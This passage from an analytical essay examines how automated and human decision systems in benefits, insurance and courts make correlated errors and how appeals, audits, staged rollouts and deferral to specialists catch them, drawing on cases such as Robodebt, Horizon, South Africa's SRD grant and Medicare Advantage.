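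The officials liked the tool, and all eight said they would use it at least sometimes. But the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without it. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3.

The tool would have looked much better if it had been compared with the questionnaires Colorado actually sent in those cases. But even without the tool, officials in the trial wrote drafts that reviewers preferred to the original questionnaires in 56% of comparisons, while they preferred the originals in 26%. These officials may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they were being observed. A before-and-after study could have credited the software with an improvement that came from any of these.

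In Magesh and colleagues' study, reviewers preferred the draft written by the model alone in 54% of 90 comparisons and the original questionnaire in 31%. By the paper's own test, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if there were no real difference, so the paper's conclusion that the model alone significantly outperformed the original questionnaires is too strong.

The tool may also have made officials more consistent. Without it, the two officials who said it often helped them find new topics wrote worse questionnaires than the others, but with it theirs were about as good. This effect is plausible, but two people are very weak evidence for it. The trial also measured the quality of the questions, not whether the resulting decisions were right. Its model was small because Colorado required software that could run on computers the state controlled, and it is now old.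 A current model would probably write better questions, so the lasting lesson is to compare staff with and without the tool under the same conditions.

### What an equal error rate hides

Software and officials can have the same average error rate and still do very different kinds of harm. Consider 100,000 eligible people and a process that wrongly refuses 3% of them. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong refusals is 3,000, and the usual variation around that number (the standard deviation) is:

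√(100,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 54

The total would therefore be close to 3,000 every year, and the errors would mostly fall on different people each time. Errors that share a cause are less predictable. Let N be the number of cases, p the error rate and ρ the correlation between errors in any two cases, where 0 means that one error reveals nothing about another and 1 means that they always occur together. Then:

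variance of the number of errors = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 542 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 1,707 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 17,059 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing pairs of files, but it makes the total number of errors about 32 times as variable. In the last row, there is a 97% chance that nobody is wrongly refused and a 3% chance that everybody is. An agency that has seen only years with few errors may believe its system is far safer than it is.

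The formula describes how errors vary when nobody knows in advance whether a defect is present. Once a defect is in the software, it tends to affect the same people every time. Over ten annual decisions, either kind of process would make about 30,000 wrong refusals. Independent errors would fall on about 26,000 different people, fewer than 300 of whom would be wrongly refused three or more times. A persistent defect could cause the same 3,000 people to be wrongly refused ten times each. The defect would affect fewer people, but they would never receive the benefit, which is probably worse if they need it to live on.

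The same problem arises when a person can try several places. Someone refused by one lender can apply to another, which protects people only if the lenders make different mistakes. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 3% of reliable applicants, independently of one another:

chance of refusal by all three = 0.03³ = 0.000027, or about 1 in 37,000

If all three use the same system and the same data, the chance is still 3%.

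It would be unfair to assume that people's errors are fully independent, though, because some applicants are difficult for everyone to assess. Suppose that 10% of reliable applicants have unusual circumstances, and that each lender wrongly refuses 21% of those applicants and 1% of the rest. Each lender still wrongly refuses 3% of reliable applicants overall.

| How the three lenders decide | Chance that all three refuse | People affected per 100,000 |
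|---|---|---|
| Separately, all applicants equally difficult | 0.0027% | About 3 |
| Separately, with 10% unusual applicants | 0.093% | About 93 |
| Same system and data | 3% | 3,000 |

Nearly all of the 93 people in the middle row have unusual circumstances. Officials can share mistakes in other ways too, because they follow the same manual, attend the same training and pick up the same shortcuts. Their errors may therefore already be correlated before software replaces them, and the software can make that correlation much stronger.

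### Shared models and vendors

Each organisation may have a good reason to adopt the most accurate tool even if everyone would be better off with more variety. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen. In their model, employers rank the same candidates using either a shared algorithm or separate human evaluators, who are less accurate. After one employer hires the top candidate in the shared ranking, the next employer using the algorithm has to choose from the rest of that ranking, including its mistakes, whereas a separate evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently. Under some conditions, each employer does best by choosing the algorithm, but together they hire worse candidates than if they had all used human evaluators.

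This result applies most directly where organisations compete for a limited number of people. Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so for them the greater concern is that the same person is refused everywhere. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues compared how often several models all failed the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent. Training the models on the same data reliably made shared failures more common. Two agencies that buy from different vendors could therefore still refuse the same people if both vendors trained their models on the same records.

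Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

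This matters to an agency that uses one language model to check another. If each model is wrong in a share p of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors in the same case:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each model is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong in about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many. The second model would still catch almost half of the first one's errors, but it would be a much weaker safeguard than if the errors were independent. The 60% figure cannot be used as ρ in this formula because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. An agency would have to measure the correlation on its own cases.

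### California's frozen unemployment claims

A single vendor's screen can do a lot of damage, as it did in California during the pandemic. Fraud in the state's unemployment programme had surged, and around the end of 2020 the state hired Thomson Reuters to look for suspicious claims among those it was already paying. The state stopped payment on about 1.1 million claims and asked the claimants to prove who they were. About 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate, according to a 2022 report by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature.

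At most about 45% of the screen's flags were therefore correct, and the state acted on the flags by cutting off people's income before checking them. The share may have been lower, because some genuine claimants probably never managed to prove their identity.

Officials working through the claims one at a time might have made as many mistakes over a year, but they could not have made them all at once. Several hundred thousand people needed the same department to restore their payments at the same time, when it was already struggling with record numbers of claims. This makes correlated errors harder to put right, even when each is simple to correct. An agency with enough staff to fix 3,000 mistakes spread over a year may take months to fix 3,000 that arrive in one week.

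### When a shared error is easier to fix

Defenders of automation reply that a shared error is easier to find than thousands of unrelated ones, and that an agency can correct it for everyone at once. They are often right. A programmer may be able to replace one wrong condition in a program in an afternoon, but no single change will fix the shortcuts of 1,500 judges if each has developed their own.

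In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) extends this argument to oversight. A court that reviews one official's decision learns little about the next, but one thorough evaluation of an AI system can apply to many decisions. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact, so reusable evaluations would save a lot of work. But an evaluation applies only to the version tested, so Caputo proposes legal rules for when an update changes a system enough to need a new review.

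The advantage depends on somebody comparing the decisions with the law and the evidence, and on somebody with authority acting on the result. With both Robodebt and the software that grants benefits to veterans' survivors, finding the problem was much easier than getting the agency to fix it.

Correcting the software does not help people it has already refused. To find them and decide their claims again, the agency needs records of which software version decided each case and which facts that version used. Finding them is much harder when the error came from missing evidence rather than a wrong condition, because the files of people wrongly refused may look the same as everyone else's. A faulty correction would also affect everyone, so an agency should test each correction on old cases before using it.

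Officials' errors are not always hard to trace. Social Security's appeals office used colour-coded tables to see which mistakes were most common in each hearing office, then changed its training and rewrote unclear guidance. It could do this because it had good data on the reasons for errors, which an agency can collect whether people or computers decide.

### When officials are the wrong standard

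Most tests of an automated system count an answer as right if it matches a person's decision. That makes sense only if the person is more reliable than the software. Because officials short of time can write vague questions, Magesh and colleagues trained their tool only on past Colorado questionnaires by officials whom managers considered among the most experienced. Before training, they had a larger language model correct the grammar and make the questions more specific.

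An answer key made from officials' past decisions can make good software look bad. Suppose that officials decide 83% of claims correctly and new software decides 95% correctly, that the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", and that their errors are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.17 ≈ 80%

The software would seem to be wrong in 20% of cases, four times its true error rate, if it were judged by how often it agreed with officials. A worse program that copied all the officials' mistakes would appear 100% accurate.

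Agencies can avoid this by having experts examine the cases where the software and the official disagree, without telling them who or what gave each answer. This would miss cases where both gave the same wrong answer, so the experts should also examine a random sample of cases where the two agree. That sample matters more if the software was trained on officials' decisions, because the two will share many mistakes.

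When a question has a definite answer, such as whether a claimant's income was below the limit, software should be judged against the law and the evidence, because an official may have applied them wrongly. When the law gives officials discretion, several answers may be acceptable, so agreement with one official is weak evidence that the software is right. Before judging the software, an agency could ask several experts to decide the same cases separately and see how much they differ.

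Good auditors already treat human judgement with this much caution. When GAO examined workers' compensation files, it wrote down its criteria, tested them and revised them. A second analyst then independently verified each set of findings, and the two analysts discussed any disagreement until they agreed. The criteria distinguished wrong decisions from those that were reasonable at the time. If an appeal succeeded only because of evidence the original official had not seen, the auditors did not count the lost money as an underpayment.

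## How wrong decisions survive appeals and return as data

An appeal corrects a wrong refusal only if the person files one and wins. So for any group of wrong refusals:

share corrected = share appealed × share of those appeals won

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people, 12% of them appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The agency then corrects 960 of its mistakes, and the other 9,040 stand. Better appeal judges would make little difference, because 8,800 wrong refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. At an 80% success rate, 62.5% of those refused would have to appeal for the agency to correct half of its mistakes.

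### Why people do not appeal

Some people never learn the real reason for a refusal. A letter may say that a claimant's income is over the limit without giving the figure the agency used. A cleaner whose employer entered a month's wages as a week's would then not know what to dispute.

Others know the reason for the decision but would have to prove a negative to overturn it. A payslip shows that someone worked, but no document shows that she had no other income. Parents on HMRC's travel list had to show that they had not emigrated.

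Many people give up rather than appeal. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed 900 poor adults who had gone without a monthly grant at least once in three months, and interviewed 58 of them. One interviewee had not appealed after hearing from others that "The appeal doesn't change anything." Men, people without a degree, people with unreliable internet access and people who had applied on someone else's phone were less likely to appeal, so the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused.

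### What successful appeals reveal about other refusals

Suppose the 10,000 wrong refusals were among 100,000 refusals in total, and that a few of the people who were rightly refused also appealed.

| | Refusals | Appealed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10,000 | 1,200 | 960 |
| Right | 90,000 | 270 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,470 | 960 |

An agency that counts only successful appeals would put its error rate at about 1%, a tenth of the true rate. A critic who sees that 65% of appeals succeeded could conclude that 65% of all refusals were wrong, which is more than six times the true rate. The critic assumes that everyone is equally likely to appeal, but in this example people who were wrongly refused were 40 times as likely to appeal as people who were correctly refused.

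The agency can see only the bottom row, which fits other explanations equally well. If only 2,000 people had been wrongly refused and 60% of them had appealed, they would still have filed 1,200 appeals and won 960. The agency can't tell an error rate of 2% from one of 10% unless it rechecks some refusals that nobody appealed.

### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require doctors to get approval before providing some care, especially expensive care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, has the most complete figures on these requests.

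| Requests for approval, 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Decided | 52.8 million |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals won in full or in part | 80.7% |

Appeals overturned about 9.3% of refusals, or roughly 380,000, and about 3.7 million stood. Nobody knows how many of those were wrong. A successful appeal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have left a document out of the original request. The figures also combine decisions by staff and by software, so they are not an error rate for AI.

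KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers refused 12% of prior authorization requests in 2025 and that 67% of appeals succeeded. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so they don't show that refusals rose or that appeals became harder to win. New federal rules require insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals, so patients can't work out what share of its refusals an insurer corrects. According to California Insider, insurers have also had to give specific reasons for refusals since January 2026, which should help people decide whether to appeal.

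A high success rate for appeals can be a sign of a good appeals process as well as bad decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of this review makes insurers look harder at their refusals. In two other markets without automatic review, 47% and 43% of appeals succeeded.

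### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's prediction tool

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has faced a class action since November 2023 over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued allege that the company used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

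The families also allege that the model has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. With so few appeals, the reversal rate is very weak evidence of how often the other refusals were wrong. But if both figures are right, appeals correct fewer than two refusals in a thousand, so the families have a strong argument that appeals do not protect patients.

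In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (February 2025), a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which described clinical staff and doctors making the decisions. He also excused them from finishing Medicare's slow appeals process first. The ruling did not decide whether the model had wrongly ended anyone's care. Patients have brought a similar case against Humana, another large insurer.

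### South Africa's automated grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults of working age with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. Software screens applications by matching data and applying a simple rule, not with a predictive model. It checks each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks the applicant's bank account, and the applicant fails if more than R624 came in that month.

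The bank check cannot show what a deposit was for. One person in the survey by Howson and colleagues had received payments for clothes their mother sewed for church members. Another had borrowed from a money lender to buy food for Christmas. About 71% of the reported rejections were for having another source of income, but the researchers judged that only 24% of respondents had too much income to qualify.

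Someone rejected for these reasons could appeal but could not explain the deposit, because the rules prohibited new evidence. The appeal simply reran the same automated checks. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *The Pitfalls of Poverty Targeting* (2024), some officials told people to get proof of unemployment from the tax authority, even though that proof could not be used in an appeal.

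In the survey, 84% of those who had applied had appealed at least once, but only 5.3% of those who appealed had ever won, so about 4.5% of the surveyed applicants had won an appeal. The great majority of refusals also stand in Medicare Advantage, where few people appeal but most who do win. The survey deliberately recruited people who had gone without the grant, and the institute that ran it is suing the government, so these percentages should not be applied to all applicants.

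According to official figures reported by The Citizen, about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded, but the government approved about 112,000 in the last financial year, which is closer to 1%. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners told the appeal court 99% of appeals were rejected, which matches the lower figure. The official in charge of appeals attributed the low success rate to "appropriate checks and balances". But running the same check twice on the same data will nearly always give the same answer, so the low success rate is not evidence that the rejections were right.

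It is unclear how many eligible people the software has rejected. The campaigners cite a 2021 estimate that it wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or 35%. That estimate was inferred from the age of the unemployment data, not from rechecking claims.

Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a drastic fall in successful applicants to the digital application process. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the government made applications online-only. But the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that month, so automation cannot explain the whole fall.

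### The South African court ruling and the appeal

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* and found both the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional (Twala, 2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly, and Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to do so. He ruled that only regular payments count as income. He also ended the ban on new evidence in appeals by deleting the word "not" from the regulation.

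The National Treasury had argued that the bank check was the most reliable way to verify income for a grant on this scale, and that a broader appeal process could correct its mistakes. Relying on bank records is reasonable, because they are usually more recent than government databases. But the Treasury underestimated the work that appeals would involve. Spending just ten minutes reading the evidence in each of 10 million appeals a year would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly 1,000 full-time staff. Twala was also concerned that people would wait too long for an appeal.

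The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* (GroundUp) reports that the government warned the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access. The court had not given judgment by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends the order, so applicants may have gained little from the ruling so far.

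About 8 million people receive the grant, but the government has estimated that about 18.3 million meet the income test. Twala found that the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million and concluded that the barriers were meant to save money. If he is right, better databases alone would not solve the problem, because accurate software would approve more people than the government had planned to pay.

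### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The same problem is even harder for people accused of a crime when the evidence against them comes from a computer. Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, showed nonexistent shortfalls in branch accounts, which the Post Office treated as evidence of theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon led to more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*. Prosecutors and courts relied on Horizon's figures, although the system did not decide who was guilty.

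Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most Post Office branches, therefore had to find evidence of a fault in software whose technical records belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly, according to Law Society Gazette Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

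The presumption is practical because most computer records used in court are accurate, and trials would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. It contributed to the scandal, but so did the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence of Horizon's faults. A stricter rule could make prosecutors answer questions about reliability that the defence did not know to ask, though it would not stop them from hiding evidence.

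By January 2024, the courts had overturned only 93 of more than 900 convictions through ordinary appeals, about a tenth. Parliament then quashed hundreds more at once with a law passed that May. The breakthrough was a 2019 High Court ruling that Horizon contained bugs, won by 555 sub-postmasters who had sued together. One sub-postmaster could see only the shortfalls at one branch, which looked like theft or carelessness, but hundreds of similar cases made a software fault much more plausible.

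The law on computer evidence has been slower to change. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption that computers work correctly. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, urged the ministry to take computer evidence seriously and to rethink both the presumption and the rule it replaced. The presumption was still in force later that year, when the Solicitors Journal called for urgent reform.

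With the Post Office's help, Britain's benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud. It is unclear whether Horizon data played any part. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) described slow progress in reviewing the cases.

The presumption applies to criminal trials, not benefit claims. But when an official accepts a computer's finding unless the claimant disproves it, the claimant is in much the same position as a defendant.

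### How a wrong decision becomes new input

A wrong decision that nobody overturns looks the same in the files as a right one. Other agencies may then copy it. South Africa's grant software, for example, rejects people whom other agencies list as receiving state student aid or unemployment insurance. In the survey by Howson and colleagues, about 4% of rejections were for being registered for student aid, but no respondent was receiving any.

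Correcting the original record may not correct the copies. Suppose five other bodies hold a copy, and each has a 90% chance of receiving and applying the correction, independently of the others:

chance that all five copies are corrected = 0.9^5 ≈ 59%

In the other 41% of cases, at least one body keeps the old version. If that body later sends its records back to the first agency, the mistake may return.

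A developer may also use the decision as a training label. In the example of 100,000 refusals, correcting the labels after successful appeals would reduce the share of wrong ones only from 10% to 9.1%. It would also skew the remaining errors toward people who were less likely to appeal. Suppose half of the 10,000 wrongly refused people had a phone and good internet access. If 20% of that half appealed and 4% of the other half did, the overall appeal rate would still be 12%.

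| | Wrongly refused | Appealed | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good access | 5,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 4,200 |
| Poor access | 5,000 | 200 | 160 | 4,840 |

The agency made the same number of mistakes about each group, but the corrected files would contain 15% more wrong refusals of people with poor access. If the groups were otherwise alike, a model trained on those files would rate people with poor access as less likely to be eligible.

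### Two districts with the same amount of fraud

Past decisions can also determine where an agency inspects next. Suppose exactly 5% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts. By chance, inspectors have so far found 60 frauds in District A and 40 in District B. The agency now makes 1,000 inspections a year, choosing claims at random within each district. The table shows the expected totals after five years under three ways of dividing the inspections.

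| How the agency divides inspections | Yearly inspections, A / B | Recorded frauds, A / B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 500 / 500 | 185 / 165 | 53% |
| In proportion to recorded fraud | 600 / 400 | 210 / 140 | 60% |
| All in the district with more recorded fraud | 1,000 / 0 | 310 / 40 | 89% |

Under the last rule, District A appears to have almost eight times as much fraud as District B. Inspectors who follow the record keep finding fraud, so the rule seems to work. The proportional rule is less extreme, but it never corrects the accidental initial difference, and the gap between the two totals grows every year.

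Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled this kind of loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The agency draws a ball, sends an inspector to the matching district, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the inspector finds a fraud. If there are two districts with equal fraud rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, each district's share of the balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If one district has even slightly more fraud, its share tends towards 100%, although a sensible agency would still send many inspectors to the other.

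An agency can correct this by adjusting for how often inspectors visit each place. Under the proportional rule, inspectors find 30 frauds in 600 inspections in A and 20 in 400 in B, a rate of 5% in both. Ensign and colleagues do much the same by counting only some of the discoveries in districts that the model often selects. Neither method works if an agency stops inspecting a district. It then needs some inspections that do not depend on past results, for the same reason that it needs them to overcome selective labels.

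Most of the evidence for runaway loops comes from mathematics and simulations. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests when police used an algorithm's predictions in a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Two of the three had helped found the company that sold such software, and a short trial could miss a loop that takes years to develop. The software also used burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report wherever the police are. Benefit fraud rarely has a victim who reports it, so an agency's records depend much more on where it looks, and the risk of a loop is probably greater.

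### Model collapse

Language models can create a different kind of loop, in which an agency uses one model to write case summaries and then trains the next model partly on those summaries. Repeating this can cause model collapse, in which models gradually lose the variety of the original data and eventually produce text that barely resembles it.

Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves an unusual circumstance, such as income from a boat, and a new model trains on 1,000 generated summaries. Even if the old model produces such cases at exactly the right rate:

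chance that none of the summaries mentions a boat = 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

If a model's training data contains no cases of a certain kind, the model is unlikely to produce any, so later models trained on its output may have no examples of them either. Errors in how each model fits its data add to this loss of cases.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

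That exception suggests keeping the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two methods, replacing the old data with new text in each generation and adding the new text to the old data. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

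Later work mostly supports the reply but qualifies it. Accumulating data means training each new model on more text, which takes more computation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) let old and new text accumulate but trained each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined, but slowly. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that even one generated example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A model that stops improving is a much milder problem than one that responds to a prompt about architecture with text about jackrabbits, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse.

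Developers also rarely train on generated text indiscriminately. Many of the same researchers found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) that using a reliable checker to select good examples can prevent the decline. Language models have kept improving while developers used more generated text, so general collapse looks unlikely if developers keep original data and filter what they add.

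An agency that trains a small model on its own summaries might not take those precautions. It should at least keep the original files, which would preserve the boat owners' cases. But those files can be wrong too, as the cleaner's payroll return was.

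## Checks that catch errors and what they cost

An agency can look for errors before it switches a system on, while a case is in progress, or after the decision. Early checks tend to be cheapest because nobody has yet lost money or had to appeal. But each check finds only some kinds of error. A lawyer comparing the system's rules with the statute can find a misreading of the law, but finding a missing return flight would require testing the travel data.

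### Testing data for a new purpose

Before an agency reuses a database, it can test it on people whose situation it already knows. HMRC could have picked 300 parents whose British employers had paid them throughout the previous five years and asked the Home Office to search for absences. If these parents took three trips abroad a year and 2% of their returns to the UK went unrecorded, as in the earlier example, about 18 of them would have been wrongly listed as absent in a one-year search and about 78 in a five-year search. The test would have needed little staff time, but it could not have included the self-employed, because payroll records do not cover them.

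British law required HMRC to run a pilot before using the travel data more widely. A board co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury considered the results and recommended the rollout. But the board mainly oversaw data sharing, as the National Audit Office explains, and HMRC did not have to tell it about later changes to the process. HMRC therefore used the same approval to run a five-year search without an early payroll check. The pilot had tested only a one-year search with that check, so it was not good evidence for the new version.

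Breaking the results down by group would also have taken little work. Northern Ireland made up 3.5% of enquiries in the 2025 rollout. If its share of the pilot was similar, HMRC had about 127 cases from there, enough to show whether those families were unusually likely to be eligible. The National Audit Office recommends this kind of analysis for future exercises.

### Staged rollout with a stopping rule

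In a staged rollout, an agency starts with a few cases and takes on more only if the results are good enough. It should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because staff who have already committed money and announced savings will be tempted to explain bad results away.

HMRC started slowly in August 2025, with 200 to 400 new enquiries a week. In mid-September it increased this to between 1,400 and 5,200 a week, apparently without a stopping rule. It could have first followed 100 enquiries to the end and agreed to stop if 50 or more of the families proved eligible. HMRC expected about 36% to be eligible. If that had been correct, the rule would have stopped the rollout less than 0.5% of the time. The real share was about 61%, and at that rate the rule would have stopped the rollout about 99% of the time.

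The agency has to wait for all 100 cases to close, because the ones that close early can be misleading. HMRC cleared eligible families much faster than it confirmed ineligible ones, so a rule based on the first 100 closed cases could have stopped even a good rollout. Waiting is the main cost. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to claimants who had moved abroad, so a three-month wait would have cost £2.5 million to £7.5 million.

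The second rollout had tighter controls, but HMRC may have relaxed them too soon. By 27 July it had opened more than twice as many enquiries as its spring pace of 50 to 100 a week would have produced, and only 16% of them had closed. Marks reports that by early September HMRC had declared the trial phase a success and moved to normal operation. It had checked that staff were following the new process, but could not yet know how most of the enquiries would end.

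### Sending uncertain cases to specialists

Some software can estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be right. An agency can let the software decide the cases with high estimates and send the rest to specialists. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 claims have high estimates and the software gets 1% of those wrong, but it would get 15% of the other 20,000 wrong. Suppose also that specialists get 5% wrong, whichever claims they receive.

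| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 3,800 |
| Specialists decide 20,000 claims picked at random | 4,040 |
| Specialists decide the 20,000 uncertain claims | 1,800 |

Having specialists review the uncertain claims cuts the errors by more than half. At 30 minutes a claim, this review would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Giving specialists random claims instead makes the results slightly worse, because they are less accurate than the software on an average claim.

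The best evidence for this approach comes from medicine. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built a system that learned when to rely on a predictive model and when to defer to a doctor. On past British breast scans, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two doctors, without missing more cancers, and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. The researchers did not use it to treat patients, and benefit cases rarely have an outcome as clear as a biopsy result.

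Routing uncertain cases to a reviewer does not catch confident mistakes. Robodebt's software correctly divided yearly income by 26, so the calculation gave no sign of uncertainty. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that letting a model decline its least certain cases can raise its average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. This happens when a model is confidently wrong about one group in particular, so an agency should check error rates by group among the cases that the software decides.

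Software can also fail to pass cases to staff when it should. The VA uses software to process claims for burial costs, including transporting a veteran's body. Its inspector general found that the software handled 90% of burial allowances correctly but mishandled an estimated 9,800 transport claims, or 79% of them, according to the news site MeriTalk. In some cases it refused claims that it should have passed to staff. The VA's software for survivors' benefits cannot refuse claims.

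### Contacting the person before acting

The person affected by a decision often has evidence that the database lacks. One phone call could have established that a mother had missed her flight because she was in intensive care. Contacting the person can reveal errors that rereading the file would not, in both rule-based systems and predictive models.

HMRC's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of giving families a month to respond before stopping their child benefit. The benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month. If HMRC had paid all 9,300 ineligible families in the 2025 rollout for another month and recovered none of it, the cost would have been about £1.1 million, or £1.8 million if each family had two children. That is about 2% or 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved. The extra month would have given about 14,400 eligible families time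 to respond before HMRC stopped their payments.

HMRC could also have afforded more staff. It had expected this work and some smaller checks to cost £28 million and save £389 million over five years, or about £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury and Cabinet Office usually ask for £3. Even if the work had cost three times as much, HMRC would have expected to save more than £4 for every £1. Those estimates predate the problems and are probably too high, but they suggest that money was not the main obstacle to a more careful process.

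Contacting people fails as a check when they do not reply, because they have moved, mistaken the letter for a scam, or been too ill to deal with it. HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews during the pilot but dropped the interviews because few people took part. In the second rollout it tried follow-up calls and texts, and reduced the kinds of evidence it asked for from four to two. One of the two is proof of the return journey, which a family may no longer have for a trip taken several years ago.

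Advance warning is less suitable when someone could use the time to hide money or destroy evidence. An agency could act quickly against a person suspected of running dozens of false claims and still warn a parent with one missing flight record before any suspension.

### Random expert audits

In a random audit, experts decide a sample of cases again, using the law and all the available evidence. If a share e of decisions is wrong, and auditors recognise every error they see, then:

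chance of finding at least one error in n cases = 1 − (1 − e)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the sample an agency needs.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 27% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes. A sample of 59 is as informative about a million claims as about ten thousand. If each file takes 45 minutes to check, 59 files take about 44 hours, which almost any agency could manage.

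The VA's blood-pressure project fell far short of this, because the VA checked the quality of only three decisions. Inspectors later found an error rate of 27%, and at that rate checking ten decisions would probably have revealed a problem. Three error-free decisions would not even rule out an error rate of 60%. The VA's normal sampling was unlikely to pick more, because the project was small and, as VA OIG explains, the department had not designed its checks to measure quality for each disability. A new system therefore needs its own sample of decisions to check.

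Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. If an agency checks 59 decisions and finds one wrong, the true error rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 9%. To measure a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the agency would need to check roughly 460 cases, which would take about 345 hours.

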